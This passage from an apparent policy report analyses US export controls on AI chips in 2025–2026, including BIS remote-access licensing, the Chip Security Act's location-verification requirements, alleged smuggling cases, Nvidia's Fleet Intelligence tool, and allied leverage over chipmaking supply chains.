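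The operator remains responsible after delivery. Under the regulations, a "transfer (in-country)" includes a change in the use of goods that stay where they are. If the operator in Johor serves Thai and Indonesian customers for a year and then rents 800 H200s to a Chinese company, it needs a licence, even if it bought the machines second-hand and dealt with no American exporter. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that suppliers shipping without a licence must tell recipients about this duty. The usual exemption for minor US content does not apply, so the operator needs a licence even if the American chip is a small part of a foreign server.

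Operators that rented out more than the limit before the rule came into force have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. BIS will decide applications case by case. It can also notify a company by letter that particular shipments need a licence, as it did with TSMC in November 2024.

BIS exempts computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", the programs that rank products in an online shop or videos in a feed, as long as someone files a report with BIS. WilmerHale points out that a system designed to generate new content does not qualify. The exemption will be hard to police because the same chips can rank videos and train a language model on the same day, and an operator who rents out whole machines normally can't see which programs run on them. Without a trustworthy meter in the chip, BIS has to rely on the customer's word about how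 the chip is used.

### Five countries and their own rules

The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to move them within those countries, regardless of who rents them. The exemption for recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent requires monthly reports. Each report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, any further end users, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. An American cloud company in Johor, Malaysia, is therefore exempt from the location-based licence requirement but not from the limit on Chinese customers.

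Holland & Knight also list the United Arab Emirates as needing licences, except for transactions that involve only preapproved entities. The Emirates had already accepted a similar exchange in November 2025, when the Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for the Emirati company G42 and the same number for Humain in Saudi Arabia, on condition that both met security and reporting requirements.

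BIS put pressure on these countries' governments as well as their companies. It warned that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US system. When it considers licences for the five countries, it will weigh how well each country's export controls work and how closely the country cooperates with US enforcement. A government can therefore improve its companies' chances of getting chips by supervising them itself.

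Malaysia had begun to do this before the rule. Since July 2025 it has required anyone exporting American AI chips or sending them through the country to get a permit and give the authorities 30 days' notice. The Vanguard USA reports that in November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said data centres would also have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Comparing the two figures could help inspectors notice when chips may be missing, though it would not show who rents a data centre's chips. For example, a data centre that imports 8,000 H100s but draws only one megawatt is not running most of them.

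Singapore has used its ordinary criminal law against diversion. In February 2025 prosecutors there charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about who would end up using the servers. Such prosecutions let Singapore act without enforcing another country's export rules, but only after someone has lied to a supplier, and they don't give the government a regular count of chips. On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department put seven Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List, including the Singapore-based data-centre operator Megaspeed.

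Malaysia's disclosure rule would give the information to Malaysian officials first, and they could decide how much to share with Washington. Local companies may find these checks easier to accept than inspections by Americans. But BIS would depend on Malaysian officials to count honestly in an industry their government wants to attract.

### Whether BIS can regulate a service

BIS had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover rented computing power, because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user. According to WilmerHale, BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress to control remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*), but it has not become law.

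BIS can answer that the rule regulates chips, which it undoubtedly has the authority to do, and that it has long restricted exports based on how the buyer will use them. This seems persuasive for a new shipment to a data centre that already has large Chinese customers. The argument is weaker for chips already installed. A change of use may count as a transfer under the regulations, but if every new rental contract is a change of use, BIS's earlier advice to cloud companies meant very little.

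BIS's claim about past deployments is even weaker. The agency says that its 2023 control on chips exported "for an entity" in China always covered data centres where a Chinese company was the main remote user, and it tells companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. The wording allows that reading, but the 2023 rule did not state it expressly, and companies had BIS's general advice when they signed their contracts. Morrison Foerster call such claims about earlier deployments "contestable".

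A court may never settle the question. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that BIS issued the rule without prior notice and comment by relying on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which also exempts BIS from most of the ordinary grounds for challenging an agency in court. BIS also warns that operators who keep serving large Chinese customers without a licence after the 90 days will "face future export restrictions", a threat that hardly depends on the answer. WilmerHale observe that the rule does not identify the existing prohibition that such a licence would lift. Operators who need chips next year still have a reason to apply for the licence.

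### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Congress may supply a clearer legal basis. The AI OVERWATCH Act began as a bill about individual licences. Under it, the Commerce Department would notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain sales to China, and Congress could block a sale by enacting a joint resolution. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026. *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (WBIW, 2026) reports that Senator Jim Banks got it into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill in July.

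By late November the lawmakers negotiating the final text were working on a ban, but reports differ on how long it would last. Lau and colleagues, writing on 1 December, describe an updated version that would permanently ban remote use of the most powerful chips as well as their sale to China. Eastland, reporting a few days later on the version that congressional leaders had approved, says the ban would last at least 18 months, cover chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and apply to China and other countries of concern. Eastland's account is the better guide because it is later, but she wrote before the release of the final defence bill.

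Trump already says China should not have Blackwell chips, but either version of the bill would go further than current policy by preventing any president from licensing them while the ban lasted. The H200 is a generation older, so on Eastland's description BIS could keep licensing it case by case. The bill also has provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely in overseas data centres. If Congress passes them, BIS would no longer have to rely on the meaning of "transfer" to control rented computing power. The ban on sales would set back verification, because Chinese companies could not obtain Blackwell chips by accepting even very intrusive inspections, and so would have no reason to offer them.

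## 2025 to 2026: the move to compulsory location checks in the United States

Before 2026, BIS tracked exported AI chips mostly through paperwork. Exporters filed shipping papers, buyers stated what they would do with the chips, and a few data centres kept inventory logs. Growing evidence that smugglers could fake this paperwork led members of Congress to seek proof of where the chips were. By early December 2026, a bill to require such proof, the Chip Security Act, was being added to the annual defence bill. Nvidia had already begun to demand location checks from some customers.

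### The evidence of smuggling

Smugglers took an estimated 140,000 AI chips to China in 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, according to the Center for AI Safety, which gives no range for the number of chips. CNAS had published the same number in 2025 as the median of a range from about 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Researchers have to infer the total from court cases, press investigations and sellers' claims. The count and the value are consistent with each other, since they imply a price of $36,000 to $50,000 a chip. If all the chips were H100s, 140,000 would be nearly three times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a rationed country over three years.

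A *Financial Times* investigation, summarised by Transformer, found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China through ports in South-East Asia over three months. That pace would amount to $4 billion a year, slightly below the estimate for 2024, although reporters can count only the shipments they trace. *The New York Times* found vendors openly selling H100s at a market in Shenzhen. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, nevertheless said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion".

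Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that in a typical smuggling operation, a shell company or distributor legally imports the chips into a country such as Malaysia. Someone then relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. A shipment can be a handful of chips or as many as 10,000.

Export law does little to stop diversion after the first sale. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server makers are liable for a reseller's diversion only if they had "knowledge" of it, though they may not ignore warning signs. The reseller is liable under US law even if it is foreign, but American officials may need its records and its government's help to prove a violation. Nvidia's chips pass through a few large distributors to many small resellers, so following the paperwork for every chip would not be feasible.

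Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, including a co-founder, in March 2026 over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to divert servers to China. The defendants allegedly showed inspectors replica servers in place of the ones they had shipped. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *Pass the Chip Security Act* adds that they allegedly used hair dryers to remove labels and attach them to other machines. If the allegations are true, even an inspector who visited the site and matched every serial number could have approved replicas.

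The Washington Examiner also reports that prosecutors announced a case on 25 March in which two Americans and a Chinese national allegedly plotted to send China 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million. That is about $283,000 a chip, which is closer to the price of an eight-chip server, so the 600 items were probably servers containing up to 4,800 chips. Confusion between chips and servers is another reason to treat smuggling totals with caution.

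Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company that BIS put on the Entity List in November 2026, was a major Nvidia customer and faced allegations that it had helped to provide restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues, citing *The New York Times*, report that Commerce Department agents investigated the company for months on suspicion of smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. The Justice Department took over the case in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said his department had followed proper procedure. Megaspeed's listing is an administrative measure, so it does not prove the allegations.

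Regular location checks could have quickly shown investigators whether Megaspeed's chips were still in South-East Asia, but not who was renting them.

### How the bill changed

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act on 8 May 2025. A week later Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, led a companion bill in the House of Representatives.

Cotton's bill, the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on covered chips before they were exported to any country. It left the choice of method open. Licence holders would have to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with.

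The same text ordered a study of further functions, and Commerce would have to require any it judged appropriate within two years of completing the study. The study had to cover ways to check what work a chip was doing and ways to change how an illegally acquired chip functioned, which could have meant a kill switch.

The later drafts omitted both subjects. The House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), a redraft dated 15 July, extended the deadline to a year and named acceptable methods. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (House Rules Committee, 2025), prepared in August for that year's defence bill, kept these changes. It was unfinished and still contained a bracketed question from the drafters about what record the department should keep. Congress didn't enact it. Huizenga tried again in June 2026 with the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print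 119–33* (2026), which is much more detailed.

| | Introduced, May 2025 | Drafts, July and August 2025 | Amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered chips | Entries 3A090 and 4A090 and related codes | The same, but Commerce may limit them to products marketed for AI data centres | Similar codes, but only data-centre products; excludes ordinary processors and network switches |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year | Report in 210 days, proposed rule in 270, final rule in one year |
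| Accepted methods | Any feasible way to verify location | On-site audit, certification by a US-based company that controls the chips, signal to a trusted server, or another reliable method | The same list, with certification also open to other companies Commerce considers reliable |
| Reporting diversion | Compulsory for licence holders | Compulsory for licence holders | Commerce may require it |
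| Study of further functions | Includes workload checks and altering smuggled chips | Omits both; covers tampering and other ways to prevent misuse | Omits both; covers tampering and other ways to prevent misuse |
| Kill switches | No exclusion | Bill does not require them | Bill does not direct Commerce to require them |

The basic duty also became narrower. The original bill was concerned with whether a chip was where its licence said it should be. The June 2026 amendment requires only reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted it to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or any other country Commerce adds. If a chip licensed for Johor turned up in Jakarta, the 2025 texts would have required a licence holder who learned of it to tell BIS. Under the June amendment, a check that ruled out China and the other embargoed countries could be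 enough, which is a much easier test for a delay-based check to meet.

The amendment leaves Commerce largely free to decide how much to demand. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March required verification "to the maximum extent practicable" (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). By June, the requirement applied only as far as it was consistent with Commerce's own recommendations, which would have to be feasible and cost-effective. Commerce could comply by recommending anything from occasional audits to signals for every large data centre in a high-risk country.

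The three named methods would give BIS different information. Suppose a company in Jakarta buys 2,000 H200s. An auditor could visit once a year and count them, but would learn little about the months in between. Certification would suit an American cloud company's Indonesian subsidiary, which would have to show that it kept continuous control of the chips, including during repair and disposal. A local company could certify its own chips only if Commerce considered it reliable. Signals could provide frequent evidence from both kinds of company while the chips were switched on and connected.

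The bill neither requires nor forbids kill switches. Both the 2025 drafts and the June amendment state only that nothing in them should be read as requiring such a mechanism or directing Commerce to require one. Some supporters overstate this provision, including the Center for AI Safety, which says that the bill forbids kill switches. The amendment also preserves the department's other enforcement powers, so buyers have no guarantee that Nvidia won't later be ordered to install a kill switch under another law.

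If the president signed the June text on 20 December 2026, Commerce would have to report to Congress by 18 July 2027, propose a rule by 16 September and issue the final rule by 20 December. It would then have another year to assess improvements, and any new requirements could come up to two years after that. The rule would apply when a company exported a chip, moved it to another foreign country or transferred it within one. It would therefore not cover chips already installed abroad unless they moved or their use or user changed. No system of checks would cover the many thousands of chips that smugglers had already taken to China.

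### The committee vote and the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment. FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* lists the official action as a recorded vote of 42 to 0, although Bloomberg Government initially reported a voice vote. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast argued that a country exporting advanced chips needs to know that they will not end up with China's military.

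Unanimous support in committee did not make the bill law. In June, Huizenga proposed an amendment to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets US military policy each year. But the defence bill that the House passed lacked chip provisions comparable to those under discussion in the Senate, Kasanmascheff reports. In July, *Tech* (2026), an article reproduced by Senator Jim Banks's office, reported that senators would include the Chip Security Act in a package of changes to their version of the defence bill, along with the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment.

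Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November after reports about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied it. According to Lau and colleagues, his return gave momentum to the bipartisan effort to put chip controls into the defence bill. The scandal probably affected the timing of the controls more than their substance, because the Chip Security Act had won its unanimous vote eight months earlier and senators had taken it up in July.

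On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the three bills needed from lawmakers to enter the final defence package. Eastland, citing people familiar with the negotiations, reports that Scott agreed shortly before opening a public hearing with Huang, and that the bills had changed little. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that senators from both parties questioned Huang about smuggling and Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed.

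As of 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had not released the final text and neither chamber had voted on it. Eastland describes the Chip Security Act as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring, which is consistent with the choice of methods in the June amendment. It is less clear whether companies would have to report suspected diversion. According to a Reuters report carried that week by The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, chipmakers would have to notify the government, but the June amendment left this to Commerce.

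Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, and Trump wants the military spending it authorises. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, puts the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures will pass at up to 65 per cent. His estimate appeared on the day Scott gave his approval, so it may now be too low. Late changes to the bill could still affect the chip measures. In 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying effort, backed by the White House, to strip the defence bill of the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers the first chance to buy AI chips.

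### Would the checks work?

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's own representatives had reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to a summary of the interview in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. As one of the bill's sponsors, Foster has an obvious interest in saying that tracking is feasible. But Nvidia's decision two and a half weeks later to require location checks from some customers makes his account easier to believe.

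The industry's objection about reliability is stronger. Running software on willing customers' chips does not show that the software can catch a determined smuggler in a country with slow or indirect internet connections. Trade associations want companies to validate the technology "at a global deployment scale" before Congress makes it compulsory. The Center for AI Safety calls this a Catch-22, because the associations oppose the deployment that would provide the evidence.

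Both sides have a point, and the June amendment partly addresses their concerns. It gives Commerce 210 days to assess the technology and consult companies and outside experts, and it lets the department vary the requirements by region. The department could begin by using signals in countries with dense networks and unannounced audits in the others. It could then use the false-alarm rate from the signals to decide whether to extend them to the audited countries.

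Rehman thinks the bill gives smugglers too much opportunity. She has no legal background and says she did not research the subject deeply, but her criticism of the audits is sound. The committee's text refers to "periodic" audits, and a company that knows the date can bring chips back for the inspection or move incriminating equipment away. The wording does not rule out surprise visits, so Commerce could provide for them in its rule. Rehman also objects to the one-year deadline, though she acknowledges that it is a maximum, so Commerce could act sooner.

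### What would they cost, and who would check?

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would cost BIS $12 million between 2026 and 2031. The money would pay for the equivalent of ten full-time employees, at an average of $240,000 a year each, to write the rules, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports for Congress. Ten people could not inspect data centres around the world, so the estimate assumes companies would do most of the checking.

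The office also expects the bill to cost companies less than $214 million a year, the threshold above which federal law treats a private-sector mandate as expensive. This estimate covers companies that don't need an export licence but would have to answer Commerce's requests for information. It excludes the cost of fitting security mechanisms to licensed chips, because the government has no obligation to grant those licences. The estimate is therefore weaker evidence that tracking would be cheap than it seems. The best available evidence on the cost of the mechanisms is still the IAPS estimate for firmware and servers described earlier.

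The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which represents a wide range of technology companies, would rather see BIS get more money and staff. Mike Flynn of ITI makes this case in *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, published by DQIndia. BIS does need more resources. Avellar and Grunewald report that the Trump administration asked for $450 million for the agency in the 2027 financial year, and they doubt that even this would be enough.

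Even with more inspectors, BIS would still need better evidence, because a new officer in Singapore would face the same forged labels as the current ones. Inspectors and location checks work better together, since BIS could use the results of the checks to decide which sites to visit first. Congress could also ask Commerce to set up a system for accrediting private auditors, which Avellar and Grunewald note does not yet exist for chip exports.

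### Would buyers leave?

ITI's main worry is commercial. Flynn accepts that companies may have good reasons to verify where chips are, but argues that a government mandate would make American technology look like an instrument of the US government. Chinese companies could then advertise their own products as free of tracking. He calls allies' concerns about American technology "unfounded" but expects them to influence purchases anyway. His argument is reasonable, because Nvidia can lose a sale when a buyer is suspicious, whether or not the suspicion is justified.

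Flynn also objects that the bill could lead to a requirement for "workload verification methods", which might oblige companies to tell the US government what customers were doing with their chips. Cotton's original text ordered a study of such methods. The June amendment does not mention them, which removes the most direct cause for concern, but it lets the Commerce Department examine "any other method" of preventing unauthorised use. Congress could reassure buyers by stating in the final text that the department may not use this clause to monitor workloads.

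Supporters think that location checks would help American exporters by giving officials an alternative to blocking sales. *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America’s Adversaries*, from Senator Tom Cotton's office, quotes him as saying that better security would allow the United States to expand foreign access to its technology. The Center for AI Safety also argues that if officials can't tell where chips go, they must either restrict sales to countries with a smuggling problem, which may push those countries towards Chinese suppliers, or accept that some chips will reach China. FDD Action (2026), another supporter, emphasizes competition with China more than wider exports.

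The benefit for exporters depends on Commerce relaxing controls on countries that receive verified chips, but the bill would require it only to recommend ways of doing so, not to adopt them. In November 2026 BIS imposed new licence requirements on Malaysia and four other countries and abolished its validated end-user scheme for data centres, which gives buyers little reason to expect looser controls. A Malaysian company could reasonably doubt that it would gain anything from installing a location check. The bill would be more attractive abroad if it guaranteed faster licensing for data centres that passed the checks for, say, a year.

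### Nvidia's own requirement

Nvidia's position changed faster than the law. It had long resisted tighter export controls and argued that location tracking threatened its customers' trust. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's public hearing, it announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are cloud providers that specialise in renting out AI computing power, to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. The Standard calls Nvidia's new openness to government limits on exports to US adversaries a notable shift.

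Nvidia had introduced the tool in 2025, and by December customers could choose whether to install it. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that it verifies which chips a data centre has and where they are, so that the Commerce Department can audit them. The software works on the same principle as the delay-based check. Nvidia has also promised to visit customers' sites after delivery to confirm that the chips are still where they should be. These visits could also cover chips that nobody has switched on yet.

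Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors. This is far more than the laboratory prototypes described earlier, which weakens the claim that location checks are wholly untested, but it is fewer than the 140,000 chips that smugglers may have taken to China in 2024. The first customers chose to install the software, and a customer planning to divert chips would have had little reason to do so. The installations are therefore better evidence that the software runs than that it catches smugglers.

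Making the tool compulsory for neoclouds addresses part of this problem. A company like Megaspeed would now presumably have to install it, but a shell company that bought servers through a reseller and never opened a data centre might not count as a neocloud. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* describes the requirement as applying to neocloud providers outside the United States, which leaves out many other kinds of buyer. The bill would apply to covered chips exported to any foreign country, whatever the buyer's business.

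TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* notes that Nvidia has not explained its procedures for enforcing the requirement or the penalties for refusing. Press accounts of the announcement do not report how precise the tool is, how often it raises false alarms, how often it checks each chip, how well it resists tampering, or whether BIS will see the raw timings or only Nvidia's conclusions. An outside researcher would need most of this information to judge whether Fleet Intelligence could have detected the schemes alleged in 2026.

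Nvidia also has a conflict of interest, because it earns money from every chip it sells, including those that are later diverted. It could reduce the conflict by letting an independent auditor run some of the landmark servers and by publishing how many chips fail the location check each quarter. Nvidia also decides how to penalize customers that ignore its requirement, and it may be reluctant to punish a valuable client. Under the June amendment, breaking the rules would violate US export law, and Commerce could keep its own record of each chip's location and user.

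### Nvidia's nationality or TSMC's factories?

The US government's leverage to require these checks comes mainly from its jurisdiction over Nvidia, which is based in California. Congress could order the company to add software to its exports under ordinary American law even if TSMC had several equal rivals. Nvidia imposed its November requirement through its own dealings with customers, under pressure from lawmakers who were about to question its chief executive, and nobody had to threaten its supply of wafers.

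The June amendment has the same focus. Companies that only fabricate chips are exempt from its security requirements, so TSMC would not have to verify the location of anything it made for Nvidia. The amendment also doesn't direct Commerce to require physical changes to a chip for location verification. TSMC might still have to answer questions, because Commerce, to maintain its record, could demand information from anyone involved in making a chip.

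Fabrication matters more to how buyers respond. Suppose a cloud company in Jakarta would earn 100 with Nvidia's chips and 40 with the best untracked alternative. By the earlier inequality, it would accept checks that cost it up to 60, including any loss of its customers' trust. If an untracked chip would let it earn 95, it would refuse any check costing more than 5. The scarcity of leading-edge factories keeps the alternative closer to 40. A rival designer outside the United States would struggle to match Nvidia's performance without TSMC, Samsung or Intel, and all three use American equipment. BIS can therefore claim jurisdiction over the rival's chips through the foreign direct product rule, and Commerce could require location checks on them too.

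The July and August 2025 texts addressed this connection by expressly allowing Commerce to apply a foreign direct product rule to foreign AI chips if needed to prevent diversion or protect American competitiveness. The June 2026 amendment omits that express power but still requires Commerce to assess foreign competition every year. Commerce could waive the location requirements, after giving Congress 30 days' notice, if the requirements unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if Commerce's existing powers had failed to deal with a large enough supply of foreign chips outside the rules. That supply would most likely be Chinese chips made in Chinese factories.

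## 2025 to 2026: Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan as holders of leverage

Congress can regulate Nvidia directly, but TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, ASML and Tokyo Electron are subject first to the governments of Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan. Each of those governments can use its own laws, for its own reasons, to block the supply of something needed to make AI chips. The US government has tried for years to persuade them to use this power the way it would. The MATCH Act, a bill on chipmaking equipment that may become part of the annual defence bill, would give some of them a deadline to do so.

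### Taiwan: export permits and the newest processes

Taiwanese companies need a permit to export what their government calls strategic high-tech commodities, and they must declare who will use the goods and for what. In June 2025 Taiwan's trade authority added 601 organisations from several countries, including Huawei and SMIC, to its list of buyers that need particular scrutiny. Taiwanese companies now need the government's approval before they ship controlled goods to either company.

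The listing changed little for TSMC, which had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. It mattered more to Taiwanese companies that sell materials, equipment and plant-building services to Chinese chipmakers. It also lets Taiwanese officials pursue their own case if another customer like Sophgo passes TSMC's dies to Huawei. They can question staff and obtain documents in Taiwan, while BIS would have to ask for that access. But the permit requirement for Huawei helps only if someone finds out that Huawei is behind an order.

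Taiwan also controls where TSMC may build. In April 2025 its legislature amended the Statute for Industrial Innovation to let the government refuse certain large investments abroad or attach conditions to them, including on grounds of national security. Officials first described the policy for chips as "N-1", meaning TSMC's overseas plants must stay at least one generation behind its best process at home. In November 2025 they described it as "N-2", or two generations behind. If 2, 3 and 5 nanometres count as successive generations, a company making 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan could then make 5-nanometre chips abroad but not 3-nanometre ones. TSMC's plant in Arizona, which makes 4-nanometre chips from the 5-nanometre family, fits within that limit.

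The rule keeps foreign customers dependent on Taiwan for the newest chips, which preserves the leverage of the Taiwanese government and of anyone who can influence it. But the government decides what counts as a generation, and it can relax the rule in a trade negotiation.

Taiwan has used chip exports to press another government in a diplomatic dispute unrelated to AI or China's army. South Africa had told Taiwan to move its representative office out of Pretoria, the capital, and had downgraded the office's status. On 23 September 2025 Taiwan announced that exporters would need prior approval to send 47 kinds of product, including chips, to South Africa, starting in 60 days. Two days after the announcement Taiwan suspended the requirement, saying that South Africa had asked for talks.

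The requirement never took effect, so how much damage it would have caused is unknown. The episode does show that Taiwan will make its own demands of buyers and can withdraw them as quickly as it makes them. A data-centre company that accepted location checks in return for a steady supply of chips would still risk disruption if its government quarrelled with Taiwan's.

### South Korea: memory at home and factories in China

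South Korea's strongest leverage over AI chips comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because Micron could not quickly replace the supply from SK Hynix and Samsung. South Korea licenses exports of strategic goods. A separate law requires companies to notify the government or get its approval before transferring designated "national core technologies", which include advanced memory processes. Prosecutors have used that law against engineers accused of taking memory designs to Chinese companies.

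The United States imposed the restriction on selling HBM itself to China. In December 2024, its Bureau of Industry and Security extended its controls to foreign-made HBM through the advanced computing foreign direct product rule.

Washington has further leverage over both companies because their large memory plants in China need American machines. Samsung's plant in Xi'an makes about 40 per cent of its NAND, the memory that keeps data when the power is off. SK Hynix makes NAND in Dalian and working memory in Wuxi. When BIS restricted chipmaking equipment in October 2022, it gave the two companies a waiver. According to Export Compliance Daily (2025), BIS extended the arrangement in 2023 by updating the companies' status as validated end users, and said it had worked closely with the South Korean government to avoid disrupting supply. That status let the plants receive American equipment indefinitely.

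On 29 August 2025 BIS announced that it would end these permissions. *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) calls them a loophole. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China* lists the three South Korean-owned plants named in the notice, one of which SK Hynix had bought from Intel. Their permissions ended on 31 December 2025, as did that of TSMC's plant in Nanjing. BIS said it intended to grant licences that would let the plants keep running, but not licences to expand them or upgrade their technology.

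In *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), BIS expected the revocation to add 1,000 licence applications a year. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C79*, a notice to exporters, describes the simpler arrangement that followed, in which BIS issues a single licence to the factory and the factory shows it to each of its suppliers. Reuters' *Washington Grants TSMC Annual Approval for U.S. Chipmaking Tool Shipments to China* (2026) reports that TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix all received annual approvals before the old permissions lapsed.

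The machines kept arriving, but a factory that takes years to pay for itself now depends on a permission that lasts 12 months. BIS can revise the terms at each renewal without proving that the company broke a rule, which it had to do before it could restore the ban on ZTE. BIS also learns from the annual applications which machines the companies want for each plant. In early November 2026 the companies still did not know their terms for 2027, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (2026).

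The same article describes how BIS has used the new system. SK Hynix wants to put American machines into an empty cleanroom at its second Dalian plant. The company argues that this is not an expansion, because the building already exists. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told SK Hynix he did not want more American equipment going to China for upgrades or extra capacity. He has not formally refused, but the company cannot proceed without his approval.

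Either BIS has been less strict about upgrades than its stated policy suggests, or the companies have found upgrades that the policy allows. Reuters' *Samsung, SK Hynix upgrading China plants to make more advanced chips*, citing four unnamed people, reports that Samsung is converting its Xi'an plant from NAND with about 200 layers of memory cells to a version with 286. One of Reuters' sources said that SK Hynix had authorisation for up to 240 layers in Dalian, where it now makes 192-layer chips. More layers store more data in the same area, so these are upgrades in the ordinary sense. Samsung says its project complies with US rules and adds no capacity. Reuters could not establish which licences BIS had granted.

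The pressure also conflicts with Washington's aim of having more chips made in the United States. Solidigm, SK Hynix's American subsidiary, is considering a $45 billion investment in two NAND plants in New York, and industry observers expected profits from Dalian to help pay for them. By holding up the Chinese plant, BIS makes the American ones harder to finance. In *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, Lee (2026) starts from the dispute over this investment and argues that the United States needs South Korean chipmakers too. Lee is right that the two countries depend on each other, although South Korea has not threatened to withhold HBM over its companies' treatment in China. Such a threat would endanger SK Hynix's supply of the American machines it needs to make HBM.

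*Chips War update*, a newsletter by kdwalmsley, relays a Reuters report that Samsung and SK Hynix were evaluating machines from AMEC, a Shanghai toolmaker, in case Washington tightened its controls. Both companies denied having tested AMEC's machines in their Chinese plants. If they bought Chinese machines, BIS would have less to withhold at each renewal.

### The Netherlands and Japan: selling machines and keeping them running

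Only ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, so a buyer has no other supplier if the Dutch government refuses a sale. No EUV machine has gone to China. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a partisan newsletter by amuse on X that opposes the act, recounts how Washington helped to stop one sale to a Chinese customer during Trump's first term. The machine contained too little American content for the United States to block the sale itself. US officials showed the Dutch government an intelligence assessment, the Dutch licence then lapsed, and ASML never shipped the machine.

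In 2023 the Dutch government extended its licensing to ASML's more advanced deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which print coarser patterns but can still make fairly advanced chips if a factory repeats the printing steps. That October, BIS went further by claiming authority over two somewhat older DUV models going to advanced Chinese plants, however little American content they had, unless the exporting country controlled them itself. In September 2024 the Netherlands brought both models under its own rules, and ASML announced that the Dutch government would therefore take over their licensing from the United States.

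Japan's controls cover more kinds of machine. In July 2023 it began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, including tools for cleaning wafers, depositing layers and etching them. The rule doesn't mention China, but exporters have an easier procedure for 42 friendly countries and territories, which don't include China. Japan's position differs from the Dutch one because Tokyo Electron competes with two American companies, Applied Materials and Lam Research, in several of these products. A refusal to sell by either country's companies therefore hurts most when the other's have to refuse too.

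The largest remaining difference is in servicing. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that American toolmakers may not maintain machines in China's advanced chip plants, while ASML and Tokyo Electron may, even machines that their governments would no longer let them sell. Engineers are constantly in these plants to recalibrate machines and replace worn parts. Existing machines also provide far more capacity than a year of new sales. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites an estimate that Chinese factories have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

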